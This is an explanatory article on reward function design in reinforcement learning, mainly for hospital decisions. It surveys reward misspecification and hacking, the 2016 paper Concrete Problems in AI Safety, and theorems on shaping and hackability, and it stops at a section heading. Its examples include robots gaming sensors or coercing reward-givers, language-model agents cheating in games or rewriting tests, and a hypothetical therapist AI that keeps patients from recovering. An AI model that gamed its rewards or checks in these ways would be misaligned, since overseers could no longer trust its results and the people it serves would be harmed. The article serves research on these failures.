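# Reward function design and the risk of biased or unexplained reinforcement learning decisions in high-stakes use

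## What a reward function is and why high-stakes use is different

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns what to do from numerical feedback on its actions. Researchers have used it to play board games, control robots and recommend drug doses based on stored hospital records. The feedback comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of the system's behaviour. People write this rule directly or build something that computes it. The system is trained to maximise the expected total of these numbers, so an outcome that the designers left out of the rule has no weight of its own, even if it matters to people.

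### The learning loop

At each step of training, the system receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The situation changes, partly because of that action, and the reward function assigns a number to the step. The next step starts from the new state. In a hospital, the state might include a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results, the action might be a dose of a drug, and the reward might depend on whether the patient recovers. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each state. To improve it, the system has to try actions whose results are uncertain, which researchers call exploration.

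One run of the task, such as one hospital stay, produces a series of rewards. Their sum is the return:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward at the first step and $T$ is the number of steps. Chance plays a part in every run, and the same policy may earn a high return with one patient and a low one with the next. A policy's score is therefore its expected return, the average over all the runs it could produce, with likelier runs counting for more:

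$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}(G)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy. Many systems also apply a discount, which makes rewards at later steps count for slightly less. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that changing the definition of the score usually changes how policies rank, and that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the score it maximises.

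The score should track the true objective, which is what the designers and the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A computer cannot train on that objective, so it trains on a proxy reward, a measurable substitute. Reward misspecification is any difference between the proxy and the true objective that changes which behaviour ranks higher. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective.

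Most rewards in medical research are formulas that researchers wrote by hand. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a 2025 study of drugs that drain excess fluid, the reward is +100 if the patient leaves hospital alive, -100 if the patient dies and 0 at every other step. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, from the same year, uses +50 for survival at 28 days, -50 for death, and a deduction of 0.3 for each point by which a standard organ-failure score rises. That score runs from 0 to 24, so a patient who went from no organ failure to the worst possible would lose 7.2 points, while the difference between surviving and dying is 100 points. If a patient goes home alive and dies a week later, the first formula gives +100 and the second gives -50. The researchers chose these numbers rather than measuring them,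 and their choices affect which treatments the system recommends.

Some systems get their reward from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human judgements. For a chatbot, for example, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. Other systems use an automatic check, such as a program that runs code the system writes against a set of tests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) calls these preference rewards and verifier-based objectives. Both leave a gap between the proxy and the true objective, because a reward model can reproduce the mistakes of the people who judged, and a check covers only what its author thought to test.

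### A worked example: discharge today or tomorrow

Suppose a hospital system may discharge a patient today or keep them one more day. A bed-day costs 1. A readmission costs $L$, a number that somebody at the hospital has to pick. The risk of readmission is 0.20 if the patient goes home today and 0.05 after one more day. Costs are negative rewards, so the expected returns are:

- Keep one more day: $-1 - 0.05L$
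- Discharge today: $-0.20L$

The extra day lowers the reward by 1 and prevents 0.15 readmissions on average. It therefore raises the expected total reward when $0.15L > 1$, or when $L$ is above about 6.7.

| Cost of a readmission | Keep one more day | Discharge today | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 5 | -1.25 | -1.00 | Discharge |
| L = 10 | -1.50 | -2.00 | Keep |

The patient and the risks are the same in both rows. Close to the threshold, a much smaller change, from 6.5 to 7, is enough to switch the decision from sending the patient home to keeping them.

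If the true cost of a readmission is 10 and the designers write 5, the reward is misspecified, because the better action now ranks lower. If they write 8, this patient still gets the right decision. But the threshold for $L$ varies by patient. It is 1 divided by the drop in risk that an extra day would bring, so a patient whose risk would fall by 0.11 should stay if $L$ is 10 and go if it is 8. With enough patients, almost any error in $L$ changes the decision for someone.

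Published models have the same shape. *Data-pooling Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Healthcare Intervention* (2022) deals with follow-up after discharge, where the hospital can send a text message, telephone or visit, and its cost is the price of the intervention plus a readmission penalty times the readmission risk. Lejarza, Calvert and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care via a data-driven policy*, worked out discharge rules from the intensive-care records of a large Boston hospital. Keeping a patient cost 1 per twelve-hour period, and the researchers varied the penalty for a failed discharge, meaning readmission or death within 30 days. At a penalty of about 2, the best policy shortened the average stay by 0.88 days compared with what the clinicians had done. At about 3, it lengthened the stay by 2.4 days. (These penalties are not on the same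 scale as $L$. The model charges them again in every later period, with a discount, so they add up to roughly 40 and 60 periods of care.)

Both policies also reduced failed discharges, by 2.00% and 2.83%. Raising the penalty by half produced a small further reduction but added more than three days in intensive care per patient. The calculation cannot show whether the reduction justifies the longer stays. No hospital followed either policy, so the figures are partly simulated. Where the policy and the clinicians disagreed, the researchers estimated what would have happened next from how often patients in similar condition had got better or worse.

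### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when a single wrong decision can seriously or irreversibly harm someone's health, safety, liberty or livelihood. Reward functions work the same way mathematically in high-stakes uses as in a board game, but three features of the setting change the effects a bad one can have.

The first is that nobody can undo the harm, whereas a system that loses a game can start another. Expected return is an average, so gains to some people can cancel losses to others. Take 100 patients like the one above, with $L$ at 5. Discharging them all today saves 100 bed-days but leads to about 20 readmissions, instead of the 5 expected if they stayed. The score goes up by 25, even though 15 more people are back in hospital. Some of them may die. A review that Lejarza and colleagues cite put mortality among readmitted patients as high as 40%, compared with 3.6%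 to 8.4% among the rest.

High-stakes settings also offer few chances to learn from errors. In a game or a simulator, designers can train on a reward, watch what goes wrong and rewrite it, thousands of times if necessary. In a hospital, each attempt would be an experiment on patients. For ethical reasons, *medR* (2026), a method for designing medical rewards, compares candidate rewards by testing them against past records rather than deploying them. Much medical work uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from stored records of past decisions and never tries an action of its own. This protects patients during training, but the policy may get its first real trial when it is used on people. Before then, researchers estimate its quality from decisions that somebody else made (off-policy evaluation). If the new patients differ from those in the records (distributional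 shift), that estimate may be wrong.

In high-stakes use, the people affected by a decision may have no part in choosing the reward behind it. A chess player who dislikes a program can stop playing. Knox and colleagues count pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake in how an autonomous car drives, and none of them buys the car or sets its reward. They also report finding no research on measuring how well a reward fits the interests of everyone concerned. In the discharge model, Lejarza and colleagues leave the penalty to hospital managers and clinicians, who can adjust it to bed capacity and resources, while the patient has no say. A hospital might reasonably start from what a readmission costs it financially, which in the US can include a federal penalty for high readmission rates, but that figure has no particular connection to how much a readmission harms the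 patient.

European law treats some of the same features as signs of high risk. The AI Act's *Article 7* lists the criteria the European Commission must weigh before adding a use to the high-risk list. They include how easily someone can reverse the outcome, whether people can reasonably opt out, and whether they are in a weak position compared with the organisation that runs the system. Under the article, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the act's Annex III.

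### Three separate faults

Complaints about automated decisions often conflate three faults. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists them: models may inherit bias from the data, pursue a reward that does not match the goals of care, or produce policies that nobody can interpret. These faults can occur together, but they have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

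A reward has the wrong objective when it ranks the wrong behaviour higher, and leaving something out is enough to cause this. The worked example penalises readmissions but not deaths, so it gives no penalty when a patient dies at home. Lejarza and colleagues found that the patients in the worst condition belonged to the groups with the lowest readmission rates, partly because many of them died in hospital and could not return. A policy based on readmissions alone could have sent such patients home and scored well, which would be reward hacking. For this reason, the researchers also counted deaths as failures.

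*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) compares two dosing policies trained by the same method on records from a set of 47,144 intensive-care stays. One policy's reward penalised only pain, while the other's also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge, with a death penalised ten times as heavily as a whole stay at maximum pain. Patients whose doctors had dosed more like the pain-only policy died more often (a correlation of 0.119), and those whose doctors had dosed more like the second policy died less often (-0.316). For patients with many other illnesses, the pain-only policy tended to favour opioids, while the second policy reduced them. The link with deaths may partly reflect how sick the patients already were, because the pain-only policy tended to copy the dosing that doctors gave to sicker patients,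 and the researchers themselves describe the result as an association. The comparison still shows how much one missing term can change a policy. Such an omission need not involve any difference between social groups, and it can occur in a reward that is easy to understand and fits on one line.

Unequal treatment can arise even when the objective is right. Suppose $L$ really is 10 and the reward function uses that value. Two groups of patients have the same true risks, 0.20 today and 0.05 tomorrow, but the hospital has few records from the second group and estimates its risk today at 0.12. For that group the system computes -1.2 for discharge and -1.5 for keeping, so it sends those patients home. Patients in the first group, who are no sicker, get the extra day, and this happens even though anyone can follow the arithmetic. Raising $L$ for everybody could close this gap, but it would also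 keep patients in both groups who ought to go home, and it would leave the bad estimate in place.

Unexplained decisions are a separate problem, because they may be correct and fair. Romero-Hernández and Camara's second policy adjusted its doses to how many other illnesses a patient had, although the models never received any diagnoses. It must have picked up some substitute from the patient's history. The researchers discovered the pattern afterwards by comparing the doses with diagnostic records, and they do not say what the substitute is. A doctor could agree with the recommended dose and still be unable to explain it to a patient's relative. A completely transparent rule can also be wrong, as when the discharge rule with $L$ wrongly set to 5 sends home a patient who should stay.

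Different kinds of evidence about these faults support different claims. A proof holds in every case that meets its assumptions, but hospitals and roads rarely meet them exactly. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change only the reward and so attribute any change in behaviour to it, though these experiments usually run in a simulator. Audits of published reward functions can show how common a flaw is, but not whether it harmed anyone. Medical records cover real patients, but they only partly record why doctors chose each treatment, which makes it hard to tell what caused an outcome. Gaps between groups are also hard to interpret because they can have many causes besides the reward. Studies of explanation test whether people understand a decision, not whether it was a good one. Reports from deployed systems give the most direct evidence of harm, but they are the least systematic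 because they depend on someone noticing the failure and an organisation being willing to describe it.

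## The 2016 argument that poor reward design causes accidents

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of ways machine-learning systems could cause accidents. They wrote about methods engineers were already using because they thought the extreme scenarios often raised in public debate, about machines more intelligent than people, made the discussion needlessly speculative. They argued mostly through examples, and the main one is a fictional robot that cleans an office. In the post announcing the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

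"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. This excludes harm that the designer knowingly accepted. For example, if a hospital sets a low readmission penalty to free up beds, knowing that patients may come to harm as a result, that harm is not an accident in this sense.

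### Three origins and five problems

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that maximising it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Two of their five problems come from a wrong objective. One is negative side effects, as when a cleaning robot does its job but knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. The other is reward hacking. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera instead of cleaning, or cover the mess with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make new ones.

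Sometimes the designer could recognise good behaviour but cannot practically check for it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could ask everyone in the office about every object, but so many questions would make it impractical to use. So it trains on something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and has to guess the rest. The paper's name for this problem is scalable oversight. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, records an interview in which Amodei gave the harder case of a concert ticket on the floor, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday and valuable if it is tomorrow.

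The learning process can go wrong even when the objective is sound. In the problem of safe exploration, a robot that experiments with ways of mopping may put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers can often prevent such accidents with fixed rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but this works only if few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. The paper lists other approaches, including practice in simulators and human checks on risky actions. The fifth problem is distributional shift. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office or wash the office dog with soap, and it may do so confidently. A medical classifier may likewise give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody sends it to a doctor for review.

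Sorting accidents by cause is useful because different causes need different remedies. More data or practice may fix a robot that misjudges an unfamiliar office, but if a robot has the wrong objective, more training won't correct that and may make the robot better at pursuing it.

### Why leaving something out is not neutral

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The straight path takes 5 seconds and goes through a vase, while the path around the vase takes 6. The returns are 5 and 4, so the robot breaks the vase. The reward function contains no instruction to do so, but it gives the vase a weight of zero, so the robot would break it to save even a tenth of a second. Amodei and colleagues make this point when they write that an objective covering one aspect of the world implicitly expresses indifference to the others.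 The discharge reward that counted readmissions likewise gave deaths a weight of zero.

A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can deduct points for breaking it, and any deduction above 1 point will make the robot go around it. But the room also contains sockets, walls and people's belongings, and nobody can list everything. People have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a careless disruption to something the designer left out is more likely to make things worse than better.

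An obvious general fix is to penalise change itself:

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

$s_0$ is the state of the room at the start, $s_t$ is its state now, $d$ measures how different the two are, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Amodei and colleagues call this approach very naive. The formula counts every change, whoever caused it. When somebody puts down a coffee cup, the penalty rises, and the robot can reduce it by taking the cup away or prevent such changes by keeping people out of the room. In a hospital, the formula would penalise a patient's recovery because it is a large change from the starting state.

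A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. The coffee cup then cancels out, because it appears in both. But "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive, and neither is a dosing system that halts an infusion. The comparison also depends on how the designers describe the state. A spinning fan changes constantly if the description records the position of its blades, but not at all if it records only that the fan is on.

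The paper also considers penalising a system's influence, meaning its power to change things whether or not it uses that power. One existing measure, empowerment, is based on how much information an agent's possible actions carry about its future surroundings. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes adds only one bit, since the agent can either press it or not. Penalising empowerment could even lead a robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues concede that people care about harm to others rather than change or influence as such. A reward that captured this would need a good model of what everyone affected wants, which designers lacked to begin with.

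### Six sources of reward hacking

The paper lists six ways a reward can end up with an easy but useless solution. The first is a partially observed goal. If a robot meant to keep an office clean is rewarded according to the messes its camera sees, it can get the same reward by not looking as by cleaning. A hospital that counted readmissions only to its own wards would have the same problem, because patients readmitted elsewhere would look like successes.

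A system with more parts and more available actions is also more likely to contain some unintended route to a high reward, just as long programs contain more bugs than short ones. For example, a player can in principle run arbitrary computer code from inside the video game Super Mario.

Some rewards depend on abstract concepts, such as whether a room is tidy, that a neural network has to learn from examples. Such networks can be badly wrong about unusual inputs. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes how researchers used artificial evolution to produce images that a network confidently misidentified. A system trained against a learned reward searches in a similar way for whatever scores highest.

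The best-known source is Goodhart's law, which Amodei and colleagues borrow from economics: a measure stops being reliable once somebody makes it the target. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and rewards it for using bleach. The correlation was real, but it held only because the robot had no reason to use bleach except to clean. Once bleach earns reward, the robot can pour it down the drain. The measure therefore looks best before anybody trains on it, which makes the failure hard to foresee from past data. (Mathematicians have since stated versions of the law formally.)

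Feedback loops are a special case. If an advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type, people click on them more, and the system counts the extra clicks as further popularity. An advertisement that was briefly popular by chance can stay on top permanently, even though the clicks no longer measure how useful it is.

Lastly, the sensor or chip that computes a reward is itself part of the environment. A program that plays a board game could in principle tamper with the sensor that counts the score. If a person supplies the reward, the system could gain by coercing that person. Amodei and colleagues consider this source particularly hard to remove.

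"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers partial defences against reward hacking and describes the limits of several. Capping the reward stops a system from chasing rare, enormous payoffs, but it would not stop a cleaning robot from turning off its camera to avoid seeing mess. Combining several rewards helps unless they share a flaw. Designers can also plant a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and stop any system that exploits it, though a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap.

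"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also acknowledges that these problems might not arise in the simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could correct them during development without much harm. An advertising system with a broken feedback loop loses some revenue until somebody replaces it, but high-stakes use rarely allows that kind of trial and error.

### Individual mistakes or shared causes

Amodei and colleagues argue that the bad objectives in these examples have general causes, such as goals that a system can only partly observe, which make the right objective hard for anyone to choose. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that the examples only show incompetent designers who should have chosen better objectives, and so are no topic for research. If they are right, research on the general causes could help many designers at once.

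"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) offered only scattered evidence that poor reward design causes accidents. It cites systems that won video games by exploiting glitches, and an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design a timekeeping circuit but produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. These cases are real, but people collect them because they are striking, so they cannot show how often careful designers fail.

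Evidence from evolutionary computation is more helpful. Programs in this field improve by mutation and selection rather than by the usual methods of reinforcement learning, and Lehman, who works in it, finds that all five problems arise there too. He says nearly everyone in the field has seen an intuitive measure of fitness produce absurd behaviour. In a project by Karl Sims, for example, virtual creatures rewarded for moving forward evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Individual incompetence can't easily explain why specialists with different tools keep meeting the same failure, though Lehman's report is an insider's impression and not a count.

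Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested part of the reply directly. They took small grid puzzles that other researchers had designed in 2017 to capture several of the 2016 problems and converted them to text for language models. Each puzzle has a visible reward and, where that differs from what the designers wanted, a hidden score for the intended behavior. In one, a boat should complete laps of a track but earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. Before training, the smaller models scored near the minimum on both measures. After training on the visible reward, they stepped back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest sizes, the visible score rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. The researchers also tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and finer-grained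 credit for individual steps, but none of these fixed the failures on which they were tested.

The experiment shows that ordinary improvements to training may not make up for a flawed reward. Because the flaws were deliberate, we can't infer from it how often a competent designer would create one by accident. The objection also still has some merit, because stating the goal better helped a good deal. When Çağatan and Zhao told a larger model, which they had not trained on the puzzles, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about -9 to 22. Another model scored 48 without any description of the task.

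In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace reward hacking to shared causes: designers compress many human aims into one number, systems search hard for high scores, and systems and their evaluators adapt to each other. They present this as a hypothesis, and a classification of known failures does not test it. On balance, the 2016 reply's first claim, that the failures have common causes, has held up well. Its second claim, that research on those causes would yield general remedies, has much less support. A shared cause does not excuse the designer, and Amodei and colleagues wrote that methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each system.

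### Three trends since 2016

Amodei and colleagues expected the problems to grow for three reasons, the first being the increasing promise of reinforcement learning. Its use has since spread widely, although not mainly in robots. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from the judgements of humans and other AI systems, and from automatic checks, as central to how developers now train large language models.

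Amodei and colleagues also expected systems and their settings to become more complex, with more things that could break and more ways to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the five language models tested in text games cheated more as the tasks became harder. This fits the prediction, although difficulty is not quite the same as complexity. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it. Another result closely matches the 2016 paper's warning that a system that finds an easy way to a high reward will tend to keep using it. Models that kept a memory from game to game tended to go on cheating once they had started.

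The third trend was toward greater autonomy. They argued that a system that only makes recommendations can do only limited harm, while one that controls machinery may do harm that people cannot correct in time. By 2026 language models were acting autonomously in programming and other software environments, and Wang and colleagues list hacks that depend on this autonomy, such as rewriting the tests meant to judge a program. Medicine has moved less far in this direction. For instance, the discharge policies of Lejarza and colleagues were never used to run a ward.

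### Omissions and later criticism

The paper lists fairness (how to stop systems from discriminating) and transparency (how to understand what a complicated system is doing) as important related topics, but discusses neither further. It therefore mainly analyses one of the three faults in high-stakes decisions, a wrong objective, rather than unequal treatment or a lack of explanation.

Accidents are hard to separate from unequal treatment. In the interview that Conn published two months later, Amodei illustrated distributional shift, one of the five problems, with a Google photo classifier that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He put much of the blame on training pictures that mostly showed white people. Lehman makes a similar connection in lending, where a model trained only to predict accurately may base its decisions on race because accuracy is a proxy for what a lender ought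 to do.

Another criticism is that the 2016 paper focuses on the wrong causes of accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three of the five problems. For safe exploration, their cases included the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to review drivers' behavior but rarely used it, and the US crash investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 weakens the paper's assumption that a human in charge keeps the harm small, because the driver could have overridden the automatic system but had come to rely on it too much.

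The cases show that a technical safeguard can work as designed and still fail because of the people around it. They do not refute the argument about rewards, since neither crash came from a badly written reward, and the Uber car was gathering data under a driver's supervision, which is quite different from a learning system trying uncertain actions. Raji and Dobbe also object to the focus on what designers intended, since a company may knowingly accept harm to people with less power. Such harm falls outside the 2016 definition of an accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the criticism to most technical safety research, on the grounds that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives.

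The paper also contains no experimental results. It proposes experiments, such as placing an agent in a toy room full of vases, rearranged for every run, to see whether it can learn to avoid them without instructions. Amodei called it "an agenda paper" in the 2016 interview and promised to follow it with tests on real systems. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) describes one result, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. In it, Amodei says he works on this because it could be dangerous if machines become much better at predicting and acting while people remain poor at specifying goals. By then he was also asking for more work on transparency, which the 2016 paper had left to others.

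Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic. In a recorded conversation among its founders, one of them describes the paper as "almost a kind of political project" that involved talking to about 20 researchers at Google to build support for publishing it. The same speaker thinks the paper's list of problems has not held up that well and that they are "not really the right problems", but still considers the paper important because it persuaded researchers that safety was a serious subject.

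## What mathematics shows about imperfect rewards

The examples in the 2016 paper show that a bad reward can cause trouble. They don't show which rewards are safe, but a proof can. One useful result predates the paper and concerns reward shaping, which means adding extra reward for steps that designers expect to lead to success.

### Extra reward for progress

Designers use shaping because many tasks pay off only at the end. A system that starts by acting at random may take a very long time to reach the goal even once, and until then it has nothing to learn from. (Knox and colleagues found shaping in published rewards for autonomous driving.)

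Suppose a goal is worth 10 points and lies five steps away, and the designer adds 1 point for every step towards it. Going straight there earns 10 + 5 = 15. Stepping back and forth for 100 steps earns 50, because half the steps are towards the goal, so a well-trained system will keep doing that and never arrive. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 case in which an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its goal and learned to circle it indefinitely.

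Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem is that adding $F$ leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks.

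The reason is easiest to see without a discount, when $\gamma = 1$. Over a whole run, the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In potential-based reward shaping, the total added reward depends only on the first and last states. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a step toward the goal earns 1 and a step away loses 1.

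| Behaviour | 1 point per step forward | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 15 | 15 |
| Back and forth for 100 steps | 50 | 0 |

With a discount, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the shaped return as $G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. In an endless run, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero if the potentials are bounded, and the starting state does not depend on the policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this preserves the order of all the policies, not only which one is best.

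Individual steps in a loop can still earn shaping rewards, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common misstatement that they all earn nothing. In the example, with a discount of 0.9, a system that stands still at the start earns 0.9 × (-5) + 5 = 0.5 in shaping at every step, which adds up to 5 after discounting over an endless run. A system that walks straight to the goal also collects exactly 5 in shaping, so standing still brings no advantage.

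*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the theorem applies only if a run never ends or finishes in a state where nothing more can happen. If a time limit ends the run, the potential of the last state stays in the sum. Suppose the limit is four steps, too few to reach the goal, and the system can either walk towards the goal or collect a prize worth 2 where it stands. The prize is the better choice, but walking towards the goal earns 4 in shaping rewards.

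Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward for individual steps comes with this guarantee if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds or what the original reward is. Another form may still work in a particular task, but somebody has to check that it does. Even experts can get this wrong. "Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping" describes a 2015 method for converting any extra reward into potential-based form. Other researchers later showed that the method could change the best policy.

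The guarantee also does not cover learning speed. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that how much shaping helps depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates of how good each state is. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the learner a hint about how to do the task but cannot correct the task's definition. If the original discharge reward ignores deaths, the shaped reward leads to the same bad policy.

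### Treating a means as an end

People can also unintentionally put a means into a reward when a reward model learns from their choices. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

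To find out how much harm this confusion can do, they built a task with three states. In the first, the reward is 0, and a system that tries to leave rarely succeeds, say once in 100 steps. In the second, the reward is -1 per step, and the system can stay or move on to the third state, the goal. There the reward is, say, 20, and the system returns to the first state. The best policy always moves on. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

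If the proxy is wrong only in the middle state, where it gives +1 instead of -1, a full round earns a proxy reward of 21 over 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1 per step. A system trained on this proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is -1 per step, the worst that any policy can do.

The general result concerns proxies that mix the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ of each state, which measures how much reward a system acting well can expect from there on, compared with its long-run average. Apart from rescaling, such a proxy has the form

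$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the mixture that comes from value. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small this share is, the proxy leads to the worst possible behaviour in their three-state task once the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to.

A common way of training reward models can produce this mixture. People compare two short clips of behaviour and may reasonably prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. The training method treats each choice as a judgement only of what happened within the clips. With one-step clips and unlimited data, a model trained on such choices learns the value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a blend of the two.

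The confusion is dangerous when the system can't revisit the rewarding states often and can stay in, or keep returning to, states that are useful but unrewarding. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients are asked to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer and longer. Once they recover, they leave, and the system collects no more reward from them. A system that earned reward for each brief success could keep patients repeating short exercises and never cure them. A provider who noticed would fix this, but might then have to fix another unintended target. The theorem covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real reward models.

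Rewarding a system for the value of each state it occupies is dangerous, but rewarding it for the change in value, $\gamma V_*(s') - V_*(s)$, is harmless because this is potential-based shaping with $V_*$ as the potential. In practice, a reward model will get the values slightly wrong. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which learned rewards that only approximated the harmless form still trained poor policies.

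### Proxies that can never mislead

Designers might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

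where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no change of policy can raise one expected return while lowering the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although doing those two is better. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as chance plays no part in which rooms the robot cleans. Roughly, an omission is safe when the combined value of everything the designer left out is no greater than the value of any single thing the designer included.

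This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the two-room proxy and 1 under the true reward. Tossing a coin and cleaning the attic only if it lands heads earns an average of 0.5 under both. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

The same thing happens in general, because expected return changes smoothly as probabilities change. Suppose a proxy and a true reward agree on the best policy and the worst one. A system could choose between these two at random at the start of each run, and by adjusting the odds it could reach any expected return in between. Now suppose a third policy's true return matches a 60% chance of the best policy, while its proxy return matches a 40% chance. A 50% mixture then has a higher proxy return than the third policy but a lower true return. To rule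 this out, the two percentages must agree for every policy, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system may use any policy that randomises afresh at every step, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score, which makes it useless. The same holds if the system is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. But if the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. A dosing system that could only choose from a short list of fixed protocols would meet this condition, though its designers would still have to find such a proxy.

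Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. Under it, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would earn no dishwashing reward but solve climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes would not discover that policy. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and proposes an alternative based on a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

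In a hospital, the natural reference would be what the doctors already do, so reward hacking would mean treating patients worse than the doctors do now. This is closer to what most people would call a failure. It is also a less demanding standard, because a policy that slightly improves on current care would pass even if it fell far short of the best possible care.

### How much an omission can cost

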